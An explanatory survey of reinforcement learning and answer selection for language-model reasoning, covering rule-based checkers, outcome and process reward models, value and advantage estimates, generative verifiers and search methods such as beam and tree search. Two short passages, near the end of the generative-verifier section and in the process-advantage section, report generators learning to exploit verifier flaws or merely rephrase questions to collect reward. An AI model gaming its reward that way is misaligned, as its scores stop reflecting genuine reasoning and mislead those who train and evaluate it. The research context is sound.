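# Reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning with generators and verifiers

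## What are a generator and a verifier, and why pair them?

A language model is a program that continues text. One way to improve its reasoning is to have it try a problem many times and score the attempts to decide which to keep. The generator is the model that writes the attempts, and the verifier, which may be an ordinary program or another trained model, scores them. Developers use verifiers to choose among a model's attempts when it answers a question. They also use them earlier, in training, where the scores become the reward for reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use such training successfully. Most of the work concerns mathematics and programming, where people can often check whether an answer is right.

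### How a generator writes

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

A model asked to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 might put most of its probability on expanding the bracket correctly, to 3x − 12, and some on the incorrect expansion 3x − 4. In one run, it samples the correct expansion, continues with x − 12 = 5 and ends at x = 17. In another, it samples the incorrect one, and because each later token depends on the text before it, the error carries through x − 4 = 5 to x = 9. Each run, from the question to a final answer, is called a rollout, and the text written so far at any point is its prefix. The working that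 leads to the answer is the chain of thought. Lambert recounts that models first produced it in response to the prompt "Let's think step-by-step".

The software can also take the most probable token every time instead of drawing at random. This setting, known as greedy decoding, is often better for a single attempt. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) tested a small model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Before any reinforcement learning, the model got 42% right with greedy decoding and 21% with random sampling. Sampling makes each attempt less accurate but produces more varied attempts, which is useful only if there is a way to tell the good attempts from the bad.

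### Kinds of verifier

The table shows how five kinds of verifier might treat the rollout that ends in x = 9. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Verifier | What it scores | Result for the faulty rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | The final answer | 0, because 9 does not match the 17 in the answer key |
| Outcome reward model | The complete solution | A single score of 0.06 |
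| Process reward model | Each step | 0.04 for the line 3x − 4 = 2x + 5, and a separate score for each later line |
| Value model | A prefix | After that same line, a 0.10 chance that the generator will still finish correctly |
| Generative verifier | The complete solution, in writing | "Putting 9 back gives 15 on the left and 23 on the right", then the verdict "incorrect" |

A rule-based checker is a program with no learned parts. In the common setup Lambert describes, the generator puts its final answer inside a marked box, a simple text search extracts it, and the checker compares it with the answer key. For code, the checker runs unit tests, which run the generated code on inputs with known correct outputs. A proof checker, which confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic, is also rule-based. A program that put 9 back into the equation and compared the two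 sides would be rule-based too, and it would need no answer key.

The other four are trained models, usually language models, and they can score a solution even when nobody has supplied the correct answer. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes the typical outcome reward model as a classifier that assigns one number to a whole chain of thought. But Lambert points out that many implementations predict the chance of a correct ending at every token and then combine the predictions, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest.

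Process reward models and value models are easy to confuse because both score partial solutions. Suppose a rollout opens by multiplying both sides of the equation by 7. The step is valid, so a process reward model should pass it. But it makes the arithmetic longer without bringing the solution closer, so a value model might lower its estimate. A value model's estimate also depends on which generator completes the solution. A strong generator will more often go back and correct the slip 3x − 4, so the same prefix deserves a higher value when that generator continues from it. Developers therefore have to keep updating the value model as they train the generator.

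It is less clear how well generative verifiers perform. Lambert reports that they tend to score lower on standard reward-model tests than models that output only a number. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* reports the reverse for mathematics and related subjects, once developers have trained the verifier on written checks that reached the right verdict. The two findings are compatible because many reward-model tests involve predicting which of two replies people would prefer, and a written calculation helps little with that.

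### Finding an answer and checking one

A second model of roughly the same ability as the first is useful mainly because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, used Sudoku to explain this in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Filling in a Sudoku grid can mean trying a great many combinations of digits, but checking a full grid takes only 27 short inspections, one for each row, column and box. Anyone with enough time could therefore solve a Sudoku by guessing and checking. Brown called the difference a "generator verifier gap" and placed all problems on a spectrum, with Sudoku at one end and naming the capital of Bhutan at the other. A person who has never learned the capital couldn't work it out in two years of thinking, and would find an answer just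 as hard to confirm as to produce.

Guessing and checking works wherever the checker is reliable. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) states the general case: any verifier can be turned into a generator that proposes candidates and tests each one, and the gap between generator and verifier is the computation this search takes. The P versus NP question in computer science asks whether a clever method can always avoid the search, so that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A language model makes the search practical because its guesses are far better than random ones.

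Checking an answer can also be as hard as producing it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking a proposed total means doing the sum again. Checking can even be harder, since fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) helps explain when checking is harder. If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can produce it can check a proposal by comparing the two, so checking is never much harder than solving. This method fails when there are many right answers. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures by giving one an extra link, but it can be very hard to tell whether two large networks drawn by someone else are the same network with the labels shuffled.

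Part of the gap between solving a problem and checking the answer also comes from work people do on the problem before the generator attempts it. An answer key makes any competition problem trivial to check, as Wei notes, and a thorough set of tests does nearly the same for code. Even the 900-digit sum becomes easy to check once someone has stored the total.

None of this guarantees that language models are better at checking answers than producing them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that they often are on factual questions, which qualifies Brown's Bhutan example. The researchers trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as a cure for a fictitious disease, and tested them after every pass through the data. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it, probably because answering yes or no means choosing between two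 tokens, while producing a name means choosing from the whole vocabulary. The gap mostly closed with further training. However, when the researchers rewrote the training sentences to change an answer, the models learned to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) is a benchmark of hard, open-ended mathematics problems on which human annotators marked each step of the models' solutions right or wrong. Three models then checked their own solutions. On all but a few problems, each model agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps than it had got right. This is weaker support than it seems, because a verifier that approved every step without reading it would agree with the annotators on exactly the share of steps that were right. Only the margin above that share reflects any ability to check.

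### A right answer somewhere in the pile

Pass@k, the usual measure of what repeated sampling can reach, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) used it for programs that had to pass unit tests. Suppose a generator solves a particular problem in one rollout out of five, and that the rollouts are independent. Ten rollouts all fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so at least one is correct with probability about 0.89.

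Pass@k for a whole benchmark is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k across its problems, where p is the generator's success rate on each problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defines it this way (RLVR is reinforcement learning in which an automatic check supplies the reward). Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting the average success rate into the formula gives too high a figure. For example, if the generator solves one problem 40% of the time and another never, its average success rate is 0.2, which would give a pass@10 of about 0.89. But ten samples will almost always solve the first problem and never the second, so the correct pass@10 is about 0.50.

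The user needs one answer, though, so the system has to choose among the ten, and a correct answer helps only if the system picks it. The simplest way to choose is a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer and needs no verifier. It works when the wrong answers are spread over many values. If the algebra generator reaches 17 in a fifth of its rollouts and every other answer is rarer, the vote returns 17. But if half the rollouts contain the same mistake with the bracket, the vote returns 9, and drawing more samples makes that outcome more likely.

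Hou measured how much the method of selecting an answer matters by drawing 32 samples from the one-billion-parameter model for each of 512 GSM8K questions. A single sample was right 20.9% of the time. At least one of the 32 was right for 77.2% of the questions, whereas the formula applied to the average success rate predicts more than 99%. A majority vote gave the right answer to 45.5% of the questions. A verifier that checked only whether the response followed the required layout reached 21.3%, hardly better than picking at random. A perfect verifier, in this case a grader with the answer key, reached 77.2%, the most any verifier could achieve with those samples.

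Bay and Yearick found a similar gap on harder problems. They analysed 256 samples per question from another small model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. At least one sample was correct for 88% of the questions, but voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The 256 samples for a typical question were only as varied as about thirteen distinct answers. The gap shrinks when the generator is strong for the task. When a 70-billion-parameter model generated ten thousand samples per question on GSM8K, every question had at least one correct sample, and voting chose the correct answer for 97% of them. More sampling cannot close the gap that remains. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that extra samples make a good candidate more likely to appear but no easier to recognise, and that reliable selection needs another signal, such as test results,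 a proof check or a trained reviewer with relevant information.

### Two uses for one verifier

The first use of a verifier is to supply that signal while the model is answering. In the simplest form, best-of-n, the generator writes n complete solutions and the system returns the one with the highest score. A verifier that can score prefixes can also be used earlier, to choose which unfinished solutions to continue. Both methods use more test-time compute, meaning computation during answering rather than training, as does a longer chain of thought. Lambert observes that, as of 2026, choosing among parallel attempts with a trained scoring model had not become common in openly documented recipes for reasoning models, several of which report a simple majority vote.

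The second use is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room near 70°F. Its actions are turning the heater on or off, and its policy is the rule for choosing between them at each temperature. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it chooses at random. Over many trials, training makes the choices that led to reward more likely, until the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

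With language models, the policy is the generator. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats each next token as an action, though many developers treat a whole answer as one action. The reward is the verifier's score, in the simplest case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answers more probable, and repeats. On the algebra problem, rollouts that reach 17 receive the reward, so the correct expansion 3x − 12 becomes more probable and the mistaken 3x − 4 becomes less probable.

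Hou remarks that researchers usually study selection and training separately, even when the same verifier serves both. Selection leaves the generator unchanged but requires extra samples for every question. Training changes the generator, which can then answer in one attempt without a verifier. An answer key is enough for training because developers pick the questions and can collect the answers in advance, but it doesn't help with a user's new question. Some users will have unit tests or a formal statement for a proof checker. To choose among answers for everyone else, developers have to train a verifier that can score solutions without a key.

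## How is a verifier trained?

Most trained verifiers are based on a method that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI published in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They released the GSM8K problems and used them to compare two ways of improving GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. One was fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, here about 7,500 problems with human-written solutions. The other was to have the fine-tuned model write many solutions and to train a verifier that picks one.

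### Labels from final answers

The generator trained for two passes over the training problems and then wrote 100 solutions to each. A rule-based checker marked each solution 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so nobody had to read them. The verifier then trained on these roughly 750,000 marked solutions. The researchers deliberately kept the generator's training short because, with more passes, its single best attempt kept improving but its 100 attempts became so alike that fewer problems had a right answer among them.

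The verifier is a language model with a small addition that turns its output into a score. It makes a prediction after every token of a solution, and training minimises the average of (vₜ − y)², where vₜ is the prediction after token t and y is the solution's mark, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Every token of a wrong solution therefore has the target 0, including the tokens before the error. A sound opening also occurs in solutions that end correctly, where its target is 1. If 60% of the solutions that share an opening reach the right answer, a prediction of 0.6 minimises the squared error for that opening. A verifier trained only on final answers therefore learns to estimate how likely an unfinished solution is to succeed, which *AutoPSV* (2024) states as a theorem. Cobbe and colleagues also tried a verifier that predicts only once, at the end of the solution. It learned faster at first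 but soon started memorising its training examples, and the token-by-token version overtook it.

When a generator with six billion parameters wrote 100 candidate solutions per test problem and a verifier of the same size chose among them, the pair slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters that answered once. The gain appeared only with enough training problems; with few, the verifier memorised right answers before it learned anything general about sound reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The researchers suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

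Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400 per problem and then declined, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier overrates. Taking a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions raised accuracy further. Voting worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100 candidates and with about the top 30 out of 3,200.

### Step labels from people

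A single grade for a whole solution does not show where an error lies, and it rewards a solution in which two errors cancel out. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, therefore had people label individual steps. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems with one step per line. Annotators read from the top, marked the first step they judged wrong or unreasonable as negative, and stopped there. The instructions defined a neutral step as one that was correct and easy to check but made no progress, and a positive step as one that also brought the solution closer. Annotators could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, so that they would not favour one route.

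The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the labelled solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model. These solutions had to contain at least one error that the model had failed to detect, so labelling them was likely to improve the model. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random.

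At the end of each step, the process reward model predicts the annotator's label as if it were the next token. Training minimises −Σ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the annotator's label for step i. If the probabilities for three steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their loss terms are 0.11, 0.22 and 1.20, so the third step contributes most of the loss.

To rank complete solutions, the researchers multiplied the steps' probabilities of being correct, counting neutral steps as correct. The product is the model's estimate of the probability that the solution contains no errors. For example, three steps at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.17. Multiplication penalises longer solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60 and two such steps give 0.90. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, but the choice made little difference. The model was tested on 500 problems, now known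 as MATH-500, and selected from 1,860 solutions to each. Its selected solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems when it used the product and 77.6% when it used the minimum.

The process reward model beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote at every number of candidates, and its lead grew with the number. On 234 questions from exams too recent to be in the training data, with 100 candidates each, the process reward model chose a right answer for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the vote. The outcome reward model beat the vote only on one set of competition problems, and did worse on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams.

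These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large process reward model to label solutions in place of the annotators, and trained small verifiers on identical solutions with each kind of label. The verifiers trained on step labels again performed better, at every amount of data. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found that the two kinds of training worked about equally well on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute that result to the smaller number of step labels in the earlier study.

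Even the large process reward model missed errors that sound plausible. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The generator counted five ways for the bags to match again, one for each colour, and gave the probability as 1/6, and the reward model accepted this count. But Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour he received, and he can return either one, so there are ten ways and the probability is 1/3.

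### Step labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human annotators with sampling. To label a step, a language model continues the solution from that point several times (eight in the main dataset), and a program checks each continuation's final answer. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

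Like a value model's score, both labels reflect the prefix's chance of success, not whether the step is correct. After the faulty line 3x − 4 = 2x + 5, a model might still recover one time in ten. With eight continuations, there would then be a 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, chance that at least one succeeds and the hard label counts the line as good. A correct step in a difficult problem can also receive 0 because the model is too weak to finish the solution.

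Wang and colleagues checked the hard labels against their own judgement of 160 steps from GSM8K. Agreement reached 86% with four continuations and fell with more, because a chance success became more likely. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of continuations rose. Verifiers trained on either kind of label performed about equally well, so the researchers used hard labels, which were easier to fit into ordinary language-model training.

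In these 2023 tests, the process reward model beat voting, but by less when the generator was stronger. With 256 candidates per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 generator, voting solved 39.4% of MATH-500, an outcome reward model 40.4% and the process reward model 44.5%. With a stronger generator from DeepSeek, the figures were 45.4%, 45.3% and 47.0%. Training on the sampled labels also produced a better verifier than training on PRM800K, but this is weak evidence that sampling beats human judgement, because the sampled dataset was four times as large and PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open generators in the test.

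A verifier can also become less useful as its generator improves. When Wang and colleagues trained the generator Mistral-7B with reinforcement learning, its majority-vote score on MATH-500 rose from 35.1% to 42.3%. Selection by the verifier had beaten the vote by 2.2 points before that training, but was 1.2 points worse afterwards. Pan and colleagues explain more generally that as a generator changes, it writes text increasingly unlike the verifier's training data. The verifier's size also matters. Wang and colleagues found that a verifier much smaller than its generator did worse than voting. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier found small verifiers remarkably effective, but in comparison with a single attempt by a fine-tuned model, which is easier to beat than a vote.

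Sampling continuations from every step takes a lot of computation. *AutoPSV* avoids this sampling by first training a verifier on final answers and then comparing its score before and after each step. If the score falls by more than a set threshold, the method labels that step as the first error. This uses less computation, but any mistakes the first verifier makes carry over into the labels.

### Step labels from a proof checker

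Sampled continuations are useful only if a program can check the final answer, and a proof has no final answer. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from the proof checker Lean instead. Given a theorem, one of Anthropic's Claude models writes a proof in numbered steps, each with a sentence of ordinary mathematics and the Lean command that should carry it out. The model does not see Lean's response, because otherwise it would fix the mistakes the researchers want to collect. Lean then runs the commands in order. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect. The verifier trains on the sentences and these labels, without the Lean commands, so once trained it can run without Lean.

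The label records only whether the Lean version of a step ran. A command can fail because of its syntax even when the mathematics is sound, so the researchers used a second model call to attempt one repair based on the error message and classify the failure. They kept only proofs whose first failure looked mathematical, which left 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps.

Another Claude model audited the labels by judging samples of the data without seeing how they had been labelled. It disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct. The negative labels looked much less reliable. In each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, the model judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound, and both classes stayed in the dataset. A large minority of the supposed errors may therefore be correct steps with a faulty Lean translation.

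The labels were still good enough to train on. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, for 500 updates on either PRM800K or the new proofs, then tested each version on five benchmarks. Each benchmark measures accuracy differently, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Before training | After PRM800K | After LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (held-out proofs from the same source) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
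| Hard2Verify (hard open-ended problems) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| PRMBench (locating the first error) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs graded by people) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| ProcessBench (short solutions) | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The test material partly explains this pattern. LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same pipeline as the new training data, while ProcessBench, where the Lean labels hardly helped, has short solutions like those in PRM800K. The experiment also did not test labels from a language model on the same proofs, so it cannot separate the benefit of Lean's labels from the benefit of training on proofs. Using the verifier to choose answers gave only a small gain. From 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, it selected a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice and 33.2% for the verifier trained on PRM800K.

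### Correctness, value and advantage

A step score can refer to the step's correctness, the value of the resulting prefix, or the step's advantage. Labels from human annotators and Lean are meant to capture correctness. Value is the prefix's chance of success, which sampled continuations estimate. Advantage is the value after the step minus the value before it.

Suppose that 7 of 10 continuations succeed from the prefix before a step and 4 of 10 succeed after it. The estimated values are 0.7 and 0.4, so the advantage of the step is −0.3. A step can have a negative advantage without containing an error. In the problem 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, squaring both sides is valid, but it produces a quadratic equation with an extra root, 7/5, that does not solve the original. The table compares this step with other first steps, using invented values.

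| First step | Correct? | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand to 3x − 12 = 2x + 5 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| Write the equation out again | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Square both sides | Yes | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Expand to 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 | No | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

Ten continuations give only a rough estimate of any of these. If the true values are 0.7 and 0.4, the standard error of the difference is about 0.21, so an estimate of −0.3 could easily arise by chance. An advantage is harder to measure than a value because it combines the errors of two estimates.

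*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes generators that restate the problem or list its constraints without finding a strategy. A process reward model gives these steps high scores because they are correct, even though they make no progress. The researchers therefore trained a separate model to predict the fraction of ten continuations from each prefix that succeed, and used both models' scores to guide the generator.

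*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) argues that step scores should include advantage because value reflects the quality of the prefix as well as that of the step. A step that lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 has a higher value than one that raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. A system that keeps the prefix with the highest value would keep the harmful step and discard the helpful one.

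Like value, advantage depends on which model writes the continuations. Setlur and colleagues show that giving each step an extra reward equal to its advantage under the generator being trained changes nothing, because reinforcement learning on final answers already credits steps this way. They instead compute advantage under a different model, which they call the prover. A very strong prover can reach the correct answer from almost any prefix and a very weak one from almost none, so in both cases the advantages are close to zero and uninformative.

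One suitable prover is the generator itself, given several attempts and a selector that picks the best. A step that lowers its chance of success in one attempt from 0.10 to 0.05 makes a difference of 0.05. With four attempts and a perfect selector, the chances become 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344 and 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185, and the difference grows to 0.16. Too many attempts can remove the difference. With 32 attempts, single-attempt chances of 0.7 and 0.4 both become practically 1. In the experiments, four attempts worked best for search. A prover can also be weaker than the generator. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was a better prover for the 27-billion-parameter version than the larger model was for itself.

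Setlur and colleagues trained models, called process advantage verifiers, to predict these advantages. To make the training data, they sampled complete solutions from the prover and then further continuations from each prefix. When they could draw only a few samples, it was better to cover more prefixes. With more samples, it was better to draw more continuations from each prefix, which reduces the noise. Search with the verifiers' scores was more than eight points more accurate than best-of-n with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, adding the scores to the final-answer reward raised accuracy by about seven points and cut the number of samples needed to about a sixth. When they instead rewarded steps for their value under a strong prover, the generator learned only to rephrase the question, since the prover could still solve the problem from there.

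### Verifiers that write out their checks

A verifier that outputs only a number doesn't use a language model's ability to work through a problem in writing. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a verifier with ordinary next-token prediction. The model reads a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the solution's score is the probability the model gives to the token "Yes". Because this training objective works for any text, they could also train the model to write correct solutions, which improved its verdicts.

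The same model can write a step-by-step check before it answers. The probability of "Yes" then depends on the check as well as the solution. Any one check may contain mistakes, so the researchers sampled 32 checks for each solution and averaged the probabilities. In one GSM8K problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each with a 20% discount for the pair, and the solution used $8 as the total for both. A verifier that output only a number scored the solution 0.999. The generative verifier identified the overlooked "each" and scored it 0.0015.

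Such a verifier needs examples of good checks. Zhang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write them and kept only those that reached the right verdict. This filter is weak on its own because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time, so they also showed Gemini a solution with the correct answer while it wrote. Verifiers trained on the resulting checks were clearly better.

On GSM8K, the verifier raised the share of problems solved from 73% for a single attempt to 93.4%. Although it was trained only on grade-school problems, it also raised the score on MATH-500 from 28% to 44.6%. Its advantage over a number-only verifier was larger on harder material. On college mathematics, it scored 56.1%, compared with 53.0% for the number-only verifier. Without the written check, answering yes or no was at best slightly better than giving a number, so the reasoning accounts for most of the advantage.

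Later developers combined written checks with step labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes GenPRM, a 2025 model that writes a rationale before labelling each step, and extends the approach to systems that look up documents, where a step also needs support from the retrieved text. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also trained their verifier to reason first, but used reinforcement learning instead of example checks. For a proof with an error, the main part of the verifier's reward is the share of correct steps it labels correct multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect. If a proof contains both kinds of step, a verifier that gives every step the same label scores zero on this part. Using reinforcement learning to train the same small model to solve problems raised its final-answer accuracy from 30.0% to 47.5% but did not make it better at checking proofs.

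Whether a verifier needs special training now depends largely on its size. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that their small trained verifiers beat a larger Gemini model that was only prompted to check the work. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports a contrary finding from 2024 that existing process reward models generalised poorly beyond GSM8K and MATH and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. In 2026 tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, Claude and GPT models without special verifier training scored well above the LeanPRM-trained verifier on Hard2Verify, ProcessBench and IMO-GradingBench, and about level with it on PRMBench. Training remains useful for a small verifier, which costs far less to run on thousands of candidates.

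A verifier that writes out its reasoning can still make systematic errors. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that both generative step verifiers and those that output only a number help a generator learn which steps to change, but that a generator trained directly on their scores can learn to exploit the verifiers' flaws without reasoning any better.

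## How does a verifier choose which reasoning paths to continue?

Methods for choosing among finished or unfinished solutions differ in how much text the generator has to write and in whether they can recover from a bad first step. We can compare them using the equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, whose solution is 17, and invented verifier scores.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Suppose the generator writes six solutions. Three contain the bracket mistake and end at 9, and the verifier scores them 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Two are correct and score 0.80 and 0.70. The last one reaches x − 12 = 5, subtracts 12 instead of adding it and ends at −7, but the verifier still scores it 0.85.

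A majority vote returns 9. Best-of-n returns −7 because it picks the single highest-scoring solution, which the verifier overrated. Verifier-weighted voting adds the scores of all solutions that share an answer. The totals are 0.45 for 9, 1.50 for 17 and 0.85 for −7, so it returns 17. It can still fail if enough solutions reach the same wrong answer. For example, twelve solutions ending at 9, each scored 0.15, would total 1.80 and beat 17.

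All three methods require n complete solutions, which the generator can write in parallel. None of them can repair a solution that starts badly, so they need another that starts well. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much extra samples help by drawing up to 10,000 per problem. For Llama 3 8B on competition mathematics, the share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best accuracy from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

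Extra samples were far more useful when tests could identify the correct ones. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system. Selecting fixes this way requires someone to have already written the tests that a fix must pass.

Recent models show a similar gap. On *LoHoSearch* (2026), a benchmark of difficult research questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 9.3% of questions correctly in one attempt. When it made 16 attempts per question, at least one was correct for 38.3% of questions. The best selection rule, which chose the answer with the highest model confidence, raised accuracy to 24.6%, achieving about half of the possible gain over a single attempt.

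### Choosing among unfinished solutions

Beam search uses the verifier after every step. Suppose the generator writes four first steps: the faulty expansion twice (0.10 each), the correct expansion (0.90) and the equation with both sides squared (0.45). The system keeps the best two and has the generator write two continuations of each, making four prefixes again. It repeats this until the solutions are complete. Because the system drops the faulty expansion after the first step, the generator writes no more text from it.

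*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) points out that best-of-n is one extreme of beam search. Each prefix gets only one continuation, so the system discards nothing until the end. At the other extreme, the system keeps a single prefix and commits to the highest-scoring step each time. Beam search with N candidates per step generates about as much text as N complete solutions. It never returns to a discarded prefix, so one low score could eliminate the correct expansion.

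Lookahead gives the verifier more information for choosing which steps to continue. Before the verifier scores a step, the generator continues from it for up to k more steps. The verifier then scores the end of that continuation and uses the result as the step's score. For example, the score for squaring both sides of an equation would reflect the quadratic equation that results. Generating the extra steps raises the compute to about that of N × (k + 1) solutions.

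Monte Carlo tree search can also return to a branch it had neglected. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, divide each round into four phases:

1. **Select.** Starting from the question, the system moves down the tree of steps written so far, favouring steps with high average scores but also ones it has seldom tried.
2. **Expand.** The generator writes new steps from the point this reaches.
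3. **Roll out.** The generator continues from a new step to a final answer, and the verifier scores the result.
4. **Update.** The system adds the score to the average of every step on the path.

A common selection rule picks the step with the largest m + c√(ln T / n), where m is the step's average score, n is its number of visits, T is the number of visits to the prefix before it, and c sets the amount of exploration. Suppose squaring both sides has averaged 0.6 over eight visits, while the correct expansion has averaged 0.5 over two because both completions contained slips. With c = 0.5, the rule gives 0.87 for squaring and 1.04 for the expansion, so the search returns to the expansion. This kind of search takes longer because each round depends on the scores from earlier rounds.

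Yao and colleagues popularized tree search over reasoning steps in 2023 with Tree of Thoughts. As *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the language model proposes intermediate "thoughts" and assesses them itself. The search can develop several thoughts at each depth before going deeper, or follow one until it looks unpromising and then backtrack. The method needs no trained verifier but relies on the model's judgement of its own work. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that in some tests Tree of Thoughts did worse than a single chain of thought or a majority vote.

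Another method considers one step at a time. The generator proposes a step, and the system accepts it with a probability equal to the verifier's score. If the system rejects the step, the generator writes another. A faulty expansion with a score of 0.10 has a 10% chance of being accepted. The system builds several solutions independently in this way and chooses the final answer by vote.

| Method | Text the generator writes | Recovery from a poor first step |
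|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n or weighted voting | n complete solutions | Only if another solution starts well |
| Beam search | About N solutions, for N candidates per step | Drops a poor prefix early but cannot restore a dropped one |
| Lookahead | About N × (k + 1) solutions | Same as beam search, with better-informed choices |
| Monte Carlo tree search | At least one completion per round | Can return to any earlier branch |
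| Accepting or resampling | Up to C proposals per step in each of N solutions | Can reject a poor step but cannot undo an accepted one |

### The distribution these methods aim for

Let P(y|x) be the probability that the generator writes solution y to question x, and let V(y|x) be the verifier's score between 0 and 1. The generator's distribution, reweighted by the verifier, is

P_α(y|x) = P(y|x) V(y|x)^α / Σ P(y′|x) V(y′|x)^α,

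where the sum runs over all possible solutions y′ and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent α sets how strongly the verifier counts. At α = 0 the generator's distribution stays as it was, and a very large α puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring solutions.

Suppose 20% of the generator's solutions end at 17, 50% at 9 and 30% at other answers, and the verifier gives a score of 0.9 to those ending at 17 and 0.1 to the rest. At α = 1, multiplying each share by its score gives 0.18, 0.05 and 0.03, so the probability of 17 rises from 20% to 69% after normalization. At α = 2, which squares the scores before multiplying, it rises to 95%.

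The case α = 1 is simple to interpret if the verifier is calibrated, meaning that V(y|x) is the probability that solution y is correct. The product P(y|x)V(y|x) is then the probability that the generator writes y and y is correct. Summing this product over all solutions gives the probability that the generator writes a correct solution. Dividing the product by this sum gives Pr(y | x, correct), the distribution of solutions given that they are correct. Sampling from the generator and discarding every incorrect solution would produce the same distribution. Weighted voting approximates this distribution by drawing solutions from P and weighting them by V, but it can only reweight solutions the generator has written.

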